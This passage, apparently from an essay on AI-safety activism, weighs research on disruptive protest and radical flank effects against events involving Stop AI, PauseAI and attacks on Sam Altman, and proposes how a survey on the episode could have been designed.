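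Weiss-Blatt's broader claim is harder to accept. Many people have heard that AI might kill everyone, and almost none of them have attacked anybody. A few days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". People can evidently get that angry about AI infrastructure without fearing superintelligence. Much also depends on whether the warnings are true. Weiss-Blatt considers them misleading, so she sees no benefit to weigh against any violence they inspire. Anyone who thinks the danger is real will want the warnings worded carefully, but won't agree to stop giving them.

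*You can't trust violence* calls it a double standard to blame a whole movement for one attacker, since people rarely do this after other political killings. The essay also suggests, as a hunch, that movements turn violent mainly because of violent repression, but concedes that the bombers of abortion clinics are an exception. That exception is uncomfortable because those bombers also thought they were preventing mass killing. Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who studies anti-technology extremism, distinguished groups that want to destroy technology by force from those asking for regulation or a pause. He told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment and, at the margins, extremism.

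Altman responded to the attack by writing that the fear of AI was justified and that everyone should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". That phrase is too broad, because it could cover a firebomb, a blockade and even a subpoena, though only the firebomb is violent and the subpoena is a lawful part of a trial. In Platformer, the journalist Casey Newton replied that Altman had helped raise the alarm himself. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Newton agreed with him that democratic control was the answer to violence, but noted that OpenAI had lobbied against regulation. People who think they can rein in AI companies by voting have less reason to turn to other tactics.

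### August 2026

On 10 August 2026 students protested at OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington, a few blocks from the White House. According to Common Dreams (2026), they complained that their generation had no guarantee of jobs after college or of clean drinking water. At the time, a pro-AI political committee, Leading the Future, was expected to spend $200 million on the midterm elections. Ellen had also included jobs in a list of present harms in 2024, when MaxRa said that the public saw no immediate danger.

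Kaufmyn went to jail four days later. Headlines stressed that she was 69, which made her a much more sympathetic figure than Kirchner. Hallam's theory would predict the attention she got. Like the students, she used much of that attention to talk about harms that people could already see.

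## What studies of disruptive protest show

Both sides of this dispute are predicting how the public will react to disruption. Researchers have tested similar predictions, mostly on climate protest. Their results look contradictory unless one separates attention, opinion of the protesters, support for their cause, and policy change, because a protest can raise one of these and lower another.

Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked roads and interrupted sporting events, got a lot of attention but was unpopular. For *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (2026), Berglund, Davis and Finnerty surveyed 250 people in July 2023. In this sample, which was not nationally representative, 83% had heard of the group, but only 7% could roughly state its demand, an end to new oil and gas licences. In another survey they commissioned, 16% of the public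 viewed the group favourably, though 82% agreed that climate change was an important issue.

The effect on policy is harder to judge. Support for banning new licences fell in the summer of 2023 and had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues mostly attribute the dip to the Conservative government's arguments about energy security, because Conservative voters moved the most and few people knew what Just Stop Oil was demanding. The group ended its disruptive protests in March 2025 and claimed to have won the ban, but nobody can say whether any party would have acted differently without the protests. Politicians also cited the group's tactics when they argued for tougher protest laws, which affect lawful campaigners too.

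### Extreme protest and public support

The best-known evidence against disruption comes from *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020). It reports six experiments in which people learned about moderate or extreme protests by various movements, including animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump groups. Protests counted as extreme if they were harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both, so the category included blocked highways as well as vandalism. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Dolan (2020) in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*. The researchers recruited them in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review.

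In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme, and in five they also supported its central cause less. These effects varied little with participants' own politics. Participants tended to see the extreme actions as immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement, and then identified with it less. Some of the anti-Trump protests made participants more willing to support Trump, which would be comparable to a blockade of an AI company making people like Altman more.

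In one scenario, quite similar to the chaining of OpenAI's door, conservative participants read about activists blocking the entrance to an abortion clinic. Their support for the anti-abortion movement fell, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The researchers also surveyed 121 activists in a pilot study. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and the activists generally expected those tactics to increase public support. That is a reason to be sceptical when activists say from experience that disruption wins people over.

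But the experiments don't test whether extreme tactics attract more attention, which is the main reason for using them. Every participant reads about the protest, whether it is moderate or extreme, whereas in real life most people never hear about a small, polite demonstration. *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020) acknowledges this and suggests that a little-known movement might start with more extreme action and become moderate later. That is a better defence of Stop AI's early blockades than the claim that they slowed OpenAI down.

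People's reactions may also fade. Social Change Lab, a London group that studies protest, found that disrupting the Grand National horse race worsened attitudes towards animals in the short term. According to Commons Library's *Disruptive Protest Tactics*, attitudes had improved after six months.

### How radicals can help moderates

Two of the same researchers later tested the radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran one online experiment on the animal rights movement, with 1,116 people, and another on the climate movement, with 1,656. Participants first read about a group whose tactics were either moderate or radical. They then all read the same description of a second, moderate group.

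Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them and slightly increased support for the moderate group. In the first experiment, support for the group using radical tactics was 2.99 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.94 when its tactics were moderate. Support for the moderate group was 5.25 when the other group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it didn't, a gain about a quarter the size of the other group's loss. In the climate experiment, the same comparison for the moderate group was 73.15 against 69.31 out of 100. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations.

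Radical tactics raise support for moderate groups through contrast. A group that lobbies and holds peaceful demonstrations seems more reasonable next to people who throw stones at oil workers' cars, so people identify with it more. A radical agenda did not raise support for the moderates in either experiment. If this applies to AI, PauseAI would benefit from Stop AI's blockades but not from Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban.

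The effect is probably smaller outside an experiment. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast unusually sharp. The radical tactics were also harsher than anything Stop AI did at OpenAI's doors. The animal rights group blocked offices, but it also threw blood and entrails at delivery trucks, and some members advocated violence. Simpson and colleagues warn that the effect could shrink or even reverse if opponents convince the public that the two groups are the same.

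Social Change Lab looked for the same effect in a real campaign, Just Stop Oil's week-long blockade of the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published a journal article on the research in 2024. For Social Change Lab's earlier report, the polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample before the blockade and 1,415 of the same people afterwards. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, the moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

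That rise in support for Friends of the Earth may not all be due to the radical flank effect, because the COP27 climate summit overlapped with the blockade and could have raised support for any environmental group. Better evidence for the effect is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to become more favorable toward Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support (p = 0.007) and 0.14 points more identification (p = 0.004). Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, so the estimate, taken at face value, accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point average rise in support.

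The survey also found no link between greater awareness of Just Stop Oil and willingness to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth. The link with support for climate policies was slightly negative but not statistically significant. James Ozden, one of the researchers, wrote in the comments on the report that about 60% of respondents said they had heard of an organisation that did not exist. Some respondents therefore probably claimed awareness to seem informed, although comparing each person's answers over time should reduce that problem.

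### Can all these results be true?

The findings are mostly compatible because the 2020 experiments measured opinions of the disruptive movement itself, while the two later studies measured opinions of a separate, non-disruptive group. A blockade can make people dislike the blockaders and, for the same reason, think better of people who campaign politely. Simpson and colleagues found both effects in the same participants.

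Results on support for the cause itself are less consistent. The 2020 experiments usually found a loss of support, but Simpson and colleagues found no harm to wider goals such as eating less meat or supporting climate policies. A survey experiment by Philippe Joly and co-authors found that people disliked obstructive climate protests, but that the protests did not significantly change their view of the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, that also found damage to the activists' image but no loss of support for climate action.

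By contrast, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment in which extreme tactics reduced support for the activist group, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies, with larger reductions for more extreme actions. It also found no evidence that a more moderate group gained support, which seriously weakens arguments that rely on the radical flank effect. The safest reading of these studies is that disruption usually reduces support for the protesters, may slightly reduce support for their cause, and helps moderates only under some conditions.

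One of those conditions may be that the moderates clearly say they disagree with the radicals. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, found that moderate climate activists won more public support by actively distancing themselves from radicals. PauseAI US therefore had a good strategic reason, as well as a moral one, to stress that it did not work with Stop AI.

### Protest against AI companies

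No published survey or experiment appears to have measured how the public reacts to blockades or other protests at AI companies. The closest study is a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, which tested messages about AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 3,467 British adults read about different harms and said how willing they were to act. Human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100.

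This result is a problem for Stop AI whatever tactics it uses, because a blockade achieves little if it draws attention to an unpersuasive message. It also suggests that Kaufmyn was sensible to talk mostly about present harms when she spoke from jail. But people may react differently when they see somebody go to jail over extinction risk than when they read about it in a survey, and the trial did not test that.

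Stop AI may have chosen a better target than the M25 blockaders did, though, because blocking OpenAI's door disrupts the company more than the public. Social Change Lab also polled people around the time of Just Stop Oil's April 2022 campaign, which mainly blocked oil depots. It surveyed roughly 2,000 people each time, found no loss of support for climate policies, and says that willingness to act rose. It suspects that people accept disruption more readily when it affects the industry rather than drivers.

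Research on AI protest has so far mostly recorded what happened. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a catalogue of challenges to AI systems and companies, includes Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic and the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause. It concludes that the letter produced no pause but did stimulate discussion of regulation and safety audits. This is some evidence on the fourth outcome, policy change, but it cannot show whether confrontation won or lost public support.

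Campaigners can also get attention without disruption. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it made with a paid creator drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anyone who defends a blockade for its publicity should compare it with paid videos like this one, as well as with a march that nobody notices.

### What this means for the subpoena

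For the subpoena to have produced a radical flank effect, people needed to know about both Stop AI and a moderate group. Most people probably didn't. Before the M25 blockade, 87% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and even if that figure is far too high, the group was famous. Nobody seems to have measured awareness of Stop AI or PauseAI. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) found that 31% of 2,000 US adults were not familiar with Altman less than two weeks after the attack on his home. The small groups protesting against him are unlikely to have been better known.

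People who had heard of both groups would also have needed to tell them apart. The groups have similar names and both want to halt advanced AI development, so the clearest difference is that PauseAI refuses to break the law. Reporters writing a short news story about the subpoena had little reason to mention that. Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter*, studies the more common situation, in which people read about one protest with no moderate group to compare it to. The 2020 experiments are a better guide to that situation than the radical flank studies.

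Even those experiments apply only if people thought they were seeing a protest. The audience booed before it could know who the man was, some early reports described him as an activist, and some people connected the subpoena with copyright lawsuits. People who thought an activist had rushed the stage might well have judged it immoral and thought worse of Stop AI, but anyone who knew he was a public defender's investigator had much less reason to and might instead have wondered why Altman was so hard to serve. I suspect the event brought Stop AI some brief attention, did nothing measurable for PauseAI and barely changed anyone's view of AI policy.

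A before-and-after survey could have checked this but would have been hard to run. Social Change Lab knew the dates of the M25 blockade in advance, but hardly anyone could have known that an investigator would reach Altman on 3 November. The second round would also have had to finish before 21 November, when OpenAI locked down its offices because of alleged threats by Kirchner. A six-month follow-up would have come shortly after the firebombing.

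The survey would have needed to ask the same people in both rounds whether they had heard of Stop AI, PauseAI and an invented group, included to catch false claims of recognition. It should have measured opinion of each group separately, and support for specific policies such as a pause, a permanent ban and ordinary regulation. Social Change Lab's *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* put the policy questions before introducing the two groups, which keeps opinions of the groups from affecting the policy answers. The second round would also have needed to ask whether people had heard about the subpoena, who they thought had served it, and whether they considered it a protest.

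A survey would have needed a large sample. If 5% of people had heard about the subpoena, a survey the size of the M25 one would have included only about 70 of them, too few to detect effects as small as those in the earlier studies. Researchers could still run an experiment, which would be cheaper. They could randomly assign people to read that an activist interrupted Altman, that a court investigator served him, or that the talk went ahead normally, and then ask everyone the same questions about Stop AI, PauseAI and AI policy.
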